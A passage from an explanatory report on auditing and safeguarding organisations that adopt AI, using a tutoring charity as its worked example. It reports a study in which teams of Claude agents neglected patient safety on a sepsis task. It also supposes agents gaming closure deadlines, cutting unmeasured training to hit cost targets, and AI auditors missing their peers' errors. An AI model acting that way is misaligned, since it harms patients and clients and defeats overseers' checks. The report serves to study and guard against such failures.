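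An audit can correct false reports, but resolution rates can still mislead if staff get more of the hard cases. Suppose staff resolve 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, while the AI system resolves 90% and 60%. Staff are better at both. But if 80% of the AI system's cases are easy and 40% of the staff's are, the AI system resolves 84% of its cases and staff resolve 83% of theirs. Companies often route work this way because it makes sense to give simple questions to software.

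To make a fair comparison, the company has to assign cases at random to the AI system or to staff, at least for a sample, and count each case in the group it was first assigned to. If the AI system hands its hardest cases to staff and the company counts them as staff cases, the two groups are no longer comparable.

### Alibaba's audit measure

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that Alibaba ran of an AI assistant on Taobao, its Chinese shopping platform. The assistant drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each customer chat, and staff could use, edit or ignore them. Staff who used the assistant finished chats sooner and received better customer ratings. The researchers also counted how many customers came back with the same issue within three days and found no significant change, so the assistant did not clearly solve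 more problems despite the better ratings.

The average also hid a loss among the fifth of staff with the highest ratings before the trial. The assistant lowered their ratings and led more of their customers to come back. Staff on Taobao handle several chats at once, and when top performers used the assistant, they spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that had worked well. A company that judged it by speed and average ratings would have given it to everyone. Auditors can avoid this mistake by reporting results separately for the best staff and the rest, although each group then needs a large enough sample.

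### Fixing a limit in advance

Researchers in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening and set a limit for the result in advance. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system decided whether each examination needed one reader or two, and helped radiologists spot cancers. This reduced their reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But screening this way might miss more cancers, which doctors would then find only between screening rounds or in the two years after a woman's last screening.

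*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers would count AI as no worse only if the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more. Their best estimate was a 12% decrease, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so AI narrowly met that standard.

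Without a limit, the company that audited its complaints could read the results in whichever way suited it. Three reasonable rules lead to different decisions:

| Rule | Result of the audit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the interval shows that AI is worse | The interval starts at 0.3 points | Stop |
| Stop if the best estimate is more than 5 points worse | The best estimate is 3.7 points | Continue |
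| Continue only if the interval rules out a gap of 5 points | The interval ends at 7.1 points | Stop |

The choice of rule also affects how many cases managers check. If they have to stop only after an audit proves harm, they have a reason to check few cases, because a small sample rarely proves anything. Requiring them to rule out serious harm before continuing, as in MASAI, gives them a reason to check many.

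The right limit depends on how much harm a failure would do. A loss of 3.7 points may be worth accepting if customers are asking about delivery dates and AI halves the company's costs, but probably not if they are reporting fraud.

### Bunching and identical ratios

An organization can sometimes find manipulation in figures it already has. One sign is bunching, in which results cluster just on the right side of a threshold. The pass mark in New York's high school exit exams was 65, and pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 on the English exam. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports that graders had raised the scores of 40% of the pupils who fell just short.

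Bunching shows that people responded to a threshold, but not whether they did harm. English emergency departments had a similar cluster just before the four-hour limit, yet the target probably saved lives. An investigator who finds a cluster still has to look at individual cases. Some bad behaviour leaves no cluster near the threshold. An AI agent with a 48-hour limit for closing cases might close the difficult ones after 47 hours, which would be easy to spot, or it might close them all after ten minutes.

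Researchers can also look for unusual patterns in test scores. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* cites a study that used such patterns to estimate that about 5% of teachers in Chicago had probably cheated. Cheating had increased under the new policy, but Jacob notes that it could explain only a tiny part of the city's gains.

In charity accounts, a ratio that stays the same when it should change may be a warning sign. Suppose Eastgate's spending grows from $1 million to $1.15 million because it offers more tutoring, and its overhead stays at $250,000. The share it spends on programs should rise from 75% to about 78%. If it reports 75% again, someone may have adjusted the accounts.

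Ling and Roberts (2024), in *Identical ratios*, tested whether this is a useful warning sign. They used Form 990 data from 2003 to 2015 for 4,063 US nonprofits, most of them large. They kept only years when a nonprofit's total spending changed by more than 5%, which left 17,451 observations. They called a program ratio identical if it moved by less than half a percentage point from the year before, which happened in 23% of cases.

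Many of these cases could be coincidence. If honestly reported ratios varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, about 23% of the changes would be that small by chance. The better evidence is that identical ratios were more common where donations or executives' pay had tended to follow the ratio in earlier years, where the nonprofit received government grants, and in states with more laws on charities' governance and disclosure. Ling and Roberts adjusted for age, size, the previous year's ratio and the size of the change in spending.

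The links remained when the analysis covered only larger changes in spending, up to 10%, and when it excluded nonprofits with ratios above 90%, which have little room to rise. But the links held only for nonprofits that reported identical ratios repeatedly, so a single identical ratio was not a useful warning. In the sample, 454 nonprofits reported identical ratios in at least three years, and 37 of these did so every year.

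Nonprofits seemed to avoid increases in the ratio as well as decreases. That makes sense if a good figure one year raises donors' expectations for the next, as in the starvation cycle. Most nonprofits that kept the ratio steady did so by changing how they divided several kinds of expense at once, usually ones that leave room for judgement, such as employee benefits, office costs and travel.

A repeated ratio can also have an innocent explanation. A charity, or accounting software set up by an AI system, may apply the same percentages every year without anyone checking them. A donor who notices a repeated ratio should ask to see the time records behind it.

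### Staggered rollouts

Jacob points out that Chicago applied its policy to all its schools at once, which made it difficult to be certain of the effect. An organization that controls its own rollout can introduce an AI system in stages and use the teams still waiting for it as a comparison group. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used such differences in timing to study customer support.

Suppose a tutoring network gives a scheduling system to four of its 12 branches in January, four more in May and the last four in September. Between January and April, the share of cancelled sessions rises from 3% to 6% in the first four branches. It also rises from 3% to 5% in the other eight, because of a bad flu season, so the system probably accounts for only one of the three percentage points. A manager who compared the first four branches only with their previous months would attribute all three points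 to the system.

The network should choose the order in which branches start at random, because managers tend to start with the branches where they expect success. With only twelve branches, one badly run branch could produce a difference of a point, so the network would want to see the same rise in the branches that start in May before drawing a conclusion.

The comparison ends in September, when the last branches get the system. A slow loss, like the one in the maintenance model, may not have appeared by then. The network could leave two branches without the system for several years, but it would give up the savings there, and tutors who moved between branches would make the comparison less clear.

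### Drills with the AI switched off

Comparing results while the AI is working can't show how an organization would cope if the AI stopped. In MASAI, screening with AI did well, but radiologists who do 44% less reading also get less practice, so their ability to work without AI could decline while the results stay good. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies did measure how doctors performed without AI, and in the study of customer support agents, AI outages allowed an unplanned test of the same thing.

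Eastgate could run its own drills by switching off the scheduling system for a day and leaving staff to arrange the sessions. It would learn most if nobody knew the date beforehand, because with a week's warning a manager could call in the one person who remembers how the old timetable worked.

A run of successful drills proves less than it seems to. If staff have a probability p of failing any one drill, the chance that they pass n drills in a row is

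(1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 5%, staff would pass 60 drills in a row about 4.6% of the time. That is unlikely but possible, so 60 clean drills still allow a failure rate of about 5%. For large numbers of drills, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is roughly 3 ÷ n:

| Drills without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
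| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At one drill a week, 300 drills would take almost six years. Many of the staff would have changed by then, so the early drills would be weak evidence about the current team.

Trials have the same difficulty with rare failures. The cancers that MASAI counted affect fewer than two women in 1,000, so even with nearly 106,000 women the researchers had only about 175 cases to compare. With a tenth as many women and the same rates, the confidence interval would have run from about 66% fewer such cancers to more than twice as many.

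Eastgate can learn more from each drill if it records how long staff take to restore the service. If they take 20 minutes in January, 30 in March and 45 in May, Eastgate has good reason to investigate, even though they passed every drill.

### Near misses and maintenance backlogs

Near misses happen more often than failures, so they can give an earlier warning. A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm. For example, a receptionist might notice in the morning that a child's afternoon session has no tutor. But reports of near misses can fall either because there are fewer errors or because fewer errors are being caught. If Eastgate lays off the receptionist, the errors will continue without being reported.

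An organization can test whether staff still notice errors by planting harmless ones, such as a booking for an invented child. If staff report six out of ten planted errors, they probably catch roughly 60% of real errors of the same kind. A fall to three out of ten would be a warning even if the number of reports of real errors stayed the same.

A maintenance backlog is easier to count. Dividing the overdue work by the time available each week shows how long it would take to clear. Suppose Eastgate has 120 hours of overdue repairs and corrections to children's records, and staff have 20 hours a week for such work, so the backlog is six weeks. If an AI agent cuts the available time to 10 hours a week, the backlog immediately becomes 12 weeks, before anything has broken. If 20 hours of new work still arrive every week, the backlog then grows by 10 hours a week, which adds another week to the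 time needed to clear it.

A manager can shrink a backlog by deleting old requests or by ending the inspections that create new ones, so someone should also inspect a random sample of the equipment and records.

### False alarms and slow losses

An organization that watches many measures will get false alarms. Suppose Eastgate checks 20 unrelated measures a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. In a month when nothing is wrong, it has a 64% chance of at least one. If this goes on, people will start to ignore the alarms. Eastgate could demand stronger evidence, but it would then miss more real losses. Repeating the check on a new sample is often better, because a false alarm has only a 5% chance of happening again. Eastgate could also choose one or two measures as grounds for stopping the rollout, and use the others to decide what to investigate.

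A slow loss may not trigger any alarm. In the earlier example, 12% of the AI system's "resolved" cases were still unresolved. Suppose this share rises by 0.3 percentage points a month and auditors check 400 cases every month. By the twelfth month the share has risen by 3.3 points, but the margin of error for a comparison with the first month is almost five points. A trend line through all 12 months uses more of the data and has a slightly better than even chance of detecting the rise. Auditors who compared each month only with the one before would probably never notice it.

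### Audits that lose their independence

An audit measure becomes less useful once its results can stop a rollout, because the team in charge of the AI system then has a reason to manipulate it. If Eastgate's manager knows which 50 children the outside testers will test in June, those children may get extra sessions in May. Chicago's state test had a milder form of this problem. According to Education Next, it was arguably the more important test before 1996, because newspapers published its results every year.

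The national test in the United States is much harder to manipulate. Klein and colleagues explain that it covers only a sample of schools, gives each pupil only some of the questions, and produces no scores for individual schools. Trained administrators give the test, not the pupils' own teachers. Eastgate could copy part of this design by having the outsiders choose children at random on the day.

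Koretz and Béguin suggest hiding audit questions inside the rewarded test. They mention a book that advised pupils in Massachusetts to use common ratios such as 3:4:5 for questions about Pythagoras's theorem, because the answers on the state test were usually whole numbers. A hidden audit question could use a triangle whose sides are not whole numbers, which pupils could solve if they understood the theorem but not if they had only memorized the ratios. Pupils would try equally hard on both kinds of question because they couldn't tell them apart.

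*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of this idea, all in mathematics. In many cases the audit questions worked as expected, despite biases that made inflation harder to detect. A company could similarly test an AI system by mixing unusual cases with known answers into the system's ordinary work, as long as the system can't recognize them.

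Using AI as the auditor would make large audits cheap, but the auditor may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the company with the 400 audited cases replaces its human auditors with a model that reads the conversations. The model catches every unresolved case handled by staff but misses two thirds of those handled by the AI system, so it finds 4% of the AI system's cases unresolved instead of 12%. The AI system's corrected rate becomes 91.2%, against 87.3% for staff, and the company reaches the opposite conclusion. Auditing 40,000 cases instead of 400 would make the company more confident in that wrong conclusion.

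People can find such errors by rechecking a sample of the cases that the model passed. In this example, rechecking 120 of the AI system's cases should reveal about ten that are still unresolved. The company can also use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a conversation, as Alibaba's researchers did when they counted the customers who came back within three days.

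## Which safeguards protect unmeasured capacity, and what do they cost?

Several safeguards can protect capacity, but each requires money or staff time, or reduces service to clients. Flexible grants are the best-studied of the safeguards covered here, and the results conflict. Charities that received them say they became stronger, but tax data show no rise in the share they spent on overhead or saved. In tests with teams of AI agents, a named safety lead with a written safety specification worked better than group discussion or review. The evidence for the other safeguards is mostly indirect.

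| Safeguard | How it protects capacity | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker rewards | There is less to gain from sacrificing unmeasured work | The first cuts may already hit capacity |
| Several metrics | A gain in one figure can't hide a loss in another | Some work still isn't on the list |
| Minimum levels | Cuts stop at a fixed point | The minimum protects waste, or becomes the normal level |
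| Protected budgets | Managers can't spend the money on anything else | Managers relabel other costs, or the grant ends |
| Human judgement | Someone can weigh what the figures omit | The person approves whatever the AI recommends |
| Staged, reversible rollout | A mistake affects fewer people | The old staff have gone by the time the damage appears |

### Weaker rewards and more metrics

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should pay a smaller bonus for countable work if that work displaces something valuable. With an AI agent, a manager can limit how far it pursues the metric. Eastgate's manager could tell the agent to cut costs by 5% and then stop, but the agent could still choose where to cut. Eastgate spends $1 million a year, so a 5% cut is $50,000, and the agent could take all of that from the $150,000 for training and tracking.

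A weaker reward also reduces the metric's benefits. Smaller fines for missing England's four-hour emergency target might have led to fewer unnecessary admissions, but also to longer waits for people with sepsis. Weak rewards make more sense for a figure like the overhead ratio, which is only loosely related to the goal.

Eastgate could also judge the agent on several figures, such as cost per hour, reading scores and the share of tutors who leave. Suppose it combines them into one total, in which each 1% saving adds a point and each 1% fall in reading scores subtracts one. An agent that cuts costs by 10% but lowers reading scores by 6% still gains four points. If Eastgate counts savings only when the other figures are no worse than before, the agent gains no points for that saving. This rule is safer, but a random dip in reading scores could block a harmless saving.

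Neither rule protects the notes that tutors write for each other, because none of the three figures covers them. More metrics also mean more reporting. If Eastgate tracks 12 figures and each takes three hours a month to collect and check, reporting will take 432 hours a year. At $30 an hour, that costs about $13,000, enough to bring eight children up to level.

### Minimum levels

An organization can set a minimum amount of spare time that an agent can't cut, however much money cutting it would save. Eastgate could require its scheduling system to leave each of its 20 tutors three free hours a week, or 60 hours in total, so that tutors could still cover for sick colleagues.

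At 40 hours a child, tutors could use those 60 hours to bring 1.5 more children up to level each week, or 75 over a 50-week year. If no more than one tutor is ever away at a time, 27 free hours are enough to cover the absence. Unless tutors do something useful with the other 33, the rule wastes them, and about 41 children a year miss out. Eastgate should therefore base the number of free hours on its absence records and review it regularly, because staff who like a quiet schedule have an interest in calling it a reserve.

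An agent that minimizes cost will cut everything to its required minimum, so a level intended as an emergency limit becomes the normal level. The agent may also meet the requirement without serving its purpose. If Eastgate requires 100 hours of training a month, for example, the agent could book the tutors to watch old videos.

### Protected budgets and flexible grants

A protected budget sets money aside for capacity and lets managers decide how to use it. The Ford Foundation has tried this on a large scale through BUILD (Building Institutions and Networks), which it launched in 2016 to strengthen social justice organizations. BUILD grants usually last five years and are highly flexible. Devex, a news site about international development, describes their budget as having two lines, one for general support and one for institutional strengthening.

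Ford commissioned the consulting firm NIRAS to evaluate BUILD, and both evaluations rely mainly on what grantees said. *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss and colleagues, 2022) reports that 91% of grantees thought the support for institutional strengthening had helped them achieve their mission to some extent or a large extent. For *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD*, Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues (2025) invited 289 grantees to take a survey and analysed 110 complete responses. In that survey, 83% said BUILD had contributed to their impact "to a large extent". There was no control group, and the evaluators considered one impossible.

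One apparent improvement may be a mistake. In the 2025 report, the share of grantees who felt more financially resilient than before BUILD rose from 76% in 2021 to 85% in 2024. But the 2022 report gave the 2021 share as 83%, and 76% as the share for grantees in the Global South alone.

The evaluators could find usable accounts for only 22 grantees. Of these, 17 had increased their liquid unrestricted assets, which they can spend quickly and on anything. The median grantee had enough to cover 10.4 months of expenses, but the median increase was only 0.9 months.

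Grantees also reported problems, which makes their praise more credible. Half reported no negative effects on their financial resilience in 2021, but only 15% did in 2024. In the later survey, 38% said that uncertainty about future BUILD funding disrupted their planning, and 30% said that growth paid for by BUILD could not last beyond the grant. Bisiaux and colleagues had already found that some grantees began cutting their BUILD investments in the third year because they expected the money to end.

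The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gives with even fewer conditions. Recipients can spend the money on anything, with no deadline and little or no reporting. Lake (2026), in *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*, puts Scott's total giving at $26.2 billion over five years.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), which advises donors, surveyed 813 recipients of MacKenzie Scott's gifts for *Breaking the Mold*, by Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025). The response rate was 43%. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. Nearly 90% of leaders said the gift had moderately or significantly strengthened their organization's long-term finances, and about as many reported no negative consequences. Ford and 11 other donors paid for the study. CEP had also received $10 million from Scott but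 did not use it for this research.

CEP also used tax filings, which don't depend on leaders' opinions. Two years after the gift, the median recipient had twice as many months of expenses in reserve as similar nonprofits. But a charity that receives most of a year's budget at once will have more in the bank for a while. Scott also looked for organizations with stable finances and experienced leaders, which might have done better than others anyway.

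Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, made a stricter comparison by matching each of 567 recipients with four financially similar nonprofits and tracking how the two groups changed after the gifts. The groups had followed similar trends since 2012, so any later difference was more likely to come from the gift. Within two years, recipients had increased their spending by slightly more than the value of the gift and attracted extra donations worth 64% of it.

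However, the charities did not spend a larger share on indirect costs or save a larger share. If donors' restrictions had kept their overhead too low, they should have spent a larger share on it once they were free to choose. Walsh therefore finds no evidence that the starvation cycle constrained them, even among those whose earlier income was more restricted.

Pay rose, with the highest-paid employee earning 9% more than at similar nonprofits, the next four 13.6% more and other staff 5.8% more. Walsh treats the larger rises at the top as a sign that some of the money went to insiders, but acknowledges that better pay may also have improved performance or kept good people.

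Walsh's result is serious evidence against the starvation cycle, but it doesn't show that capacity stayed the same. If a charity with 15% overhead grows from $8 million to $12 million and keeps the same ratio, its overhead spending rises from $1.2 million to $1.8 million. Larger charities' overhead ratios also tend to fall as they grow, as Lecy and Searing found, so a constant ratio could hide an increase relative to the expected decline. Recipients also had a reason to keep the reported ratio low, because they still needed other donors, who may have been watching it.

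None of these studies compares a flexible grant with a restricted one of the same size, so they can't show how much of any benefit came from the flexibility and how much from the money.

### Leaving the decision with a person

Money for capacity helps only if somebody knows where to spend it. When an AI system makes the decisions, people may stop finding out where it is needed. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans have modeled this problem, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel" when they rely on AI.

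Suppose Eastgate has to choose a reading plan for each child. A tutor can visit the child's school first and learn things that aren't in the records:

| Who decides | Does the tutor visit? | Right plans per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | No | 80 |
| AI system, using the tutor's notes | Yes | 92 |
| Tutor, using the AI's forecast | Yes | 88 |

With the same information, the AI chooses better than the tutor. But a tutor who knows that the AI will decide has less reason to visit. When the AI decides, Eastgate gets 92 right plans if tutors keep visiting and 80 if they stop. When the tutor decides, the tutor is more likely to visit because the visit can change the outcome. Eastgate then gets 88 right plans, eight more than when the AI decides without visits. If each visit takes an hour, those eight plans cost $3,000, or $375 each.

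Now suppose the AI improves and can choose 85 plans correctly without the visits. If tutors begin to trust it and stop visiting, the total falls from 88 to 85 even though the forecasts are better. In the economists' model, an organization that needs people's effort may therefore invest less in the AI's reliability. Once the AI can choose more than 88 plans correctly on its own, Eastgate should let it decide.

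This argument assumes that having the final say motivates people. It may not if they are overworked, or if they risk punishment for disagreeing with the AI, as naviHealth's staff reportedly did when rehabilitation stays exceeded the forecasts. Tutors may also prefer the plan that is easiest to teach. Eastgate could pay them for each visit and let the AI decide, but then some might make very short visits.

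People can also judge work after it is done. A senior tutor who watches some sessions and reads the notes can notice useful work that no metric covers. If this takes four hours per tutor every three months, it adds up to 320 hours a year and costs Eastgate $9,600, enough to help six children. The senior tutor might favour friends, or simply base the ratings on each tutor's session count.

### Teams of AI agents

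AI agents can also leave a problem for someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They repeated the tests with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To catch 95% of those cases, the program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharge the others at $500 each, for an average of at least $1,445.

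With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An organization therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

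The researchers then changed how the team worked. Averaged across the models, the safety score rose by this many percentage points compared with the ordinary team:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

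The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification and shared it with everyone. Using both was most reliable, although it did not fully close the gap on the news task. The gains from the group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on news could be due to chance.

Reviews by specialists, other programmers or the manager did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety, or having them report concerns to the manager, wasn't enough either.

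Srinivasan and colleagues think the main problem was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to the others to act. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm and try to fix it. Statistically, those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could be chance, so something else probably mattered there.

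If Eastgate uses a team of agents, it could put one in charge of protecting capacity and let it reverse the others' cuts. Eastgate would also need a written list of what to protect, such as training, notes and cover for absences. Protecting capacity would be harder than the sepsis task, where the agents had an explicit safety goal and data to test it with. Anthropic's fellowship program supported the study, which tested only Claude models.

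### Keeping a way back

A staged rollout limits how many people a mistake affects, but the organization can reverse the rollout only if it still has the staff and skills that the AI was meant to replace. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia could offer 45 workers their jobs back because it reversed its decision within weeks. A company that has cut its junior hiring would need years to train the people it is missing.

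Suppose an AI scheduler could replace two coordinators who together cost Eastgate $60,000 a year. Keeping them for the first six months costs $30,000. If Eastgate dismisses them immediately and then needs them back, recruitment, training and cancelled sessions will cost it $90,000. Keeping them is cheaper on average if the chance of needing them back in those six months is more than one in three.

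The coordinators also need to keep practising, or Eastgate will be paying for a backup that doesn't work. A six-month trial is too short to catch a slow decline. In one version of the maintenance model, a harmful cut looked good for seven years, so a trial this short would have ended with a recommendation to continue.

### Serving more children now or keeping a reserve

Charities often have to decide how much to keep in reserve when money is short and demand is high. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) cites CEP figures showing that 69% of nonprofits had lost funding in 2025 and 73% of nonprofit leaders reported higher demand in 2026. Organizations that received one of Scott's gifts in 2020 faced the same choice, and by mid-2024 they had spent a median of 60% of it. The rest protected them against a bad year but had not yet paid for any services.

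Suppose Eastgate unexpectedly receives $160,000. It can spend the money this year to bring 100 more children up to level, at $1,600 each, or keep it for a year in case it loses a grant of the same size. If it lost the grant and had no reserve, it would help 100 fewer children next year. It would also have to lay off trained tutors, and their untrained replacements would help 60 fewer children after that. The reserve would prevent both losses.

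If Eastgate keeps its grant, it can spend the reserve on tutoring a year late. By then the children on the waiting list are further behind, so the money helps only 90 of them. If p is the chance of losing the grant, the reserve helps an average of

160p + 90(1 − p)

children:

| Chance of losing the grant | Spend the money now | Keep a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 93.5 |
| 14.3% | 100 | 100 |
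| 30% | 100 | 111 |

Eastgate should keep the reserve if the chance of losing the grant is above about 14%. That threshold depends heavily on how much lasting damage the layoffs would do. If the replacements would help 10 fewer children rather than 60 fewer, the threshold rises to 50%. At a 30% chance of losing the grant, Eastgate would then do better to spend the money on tutoring now.
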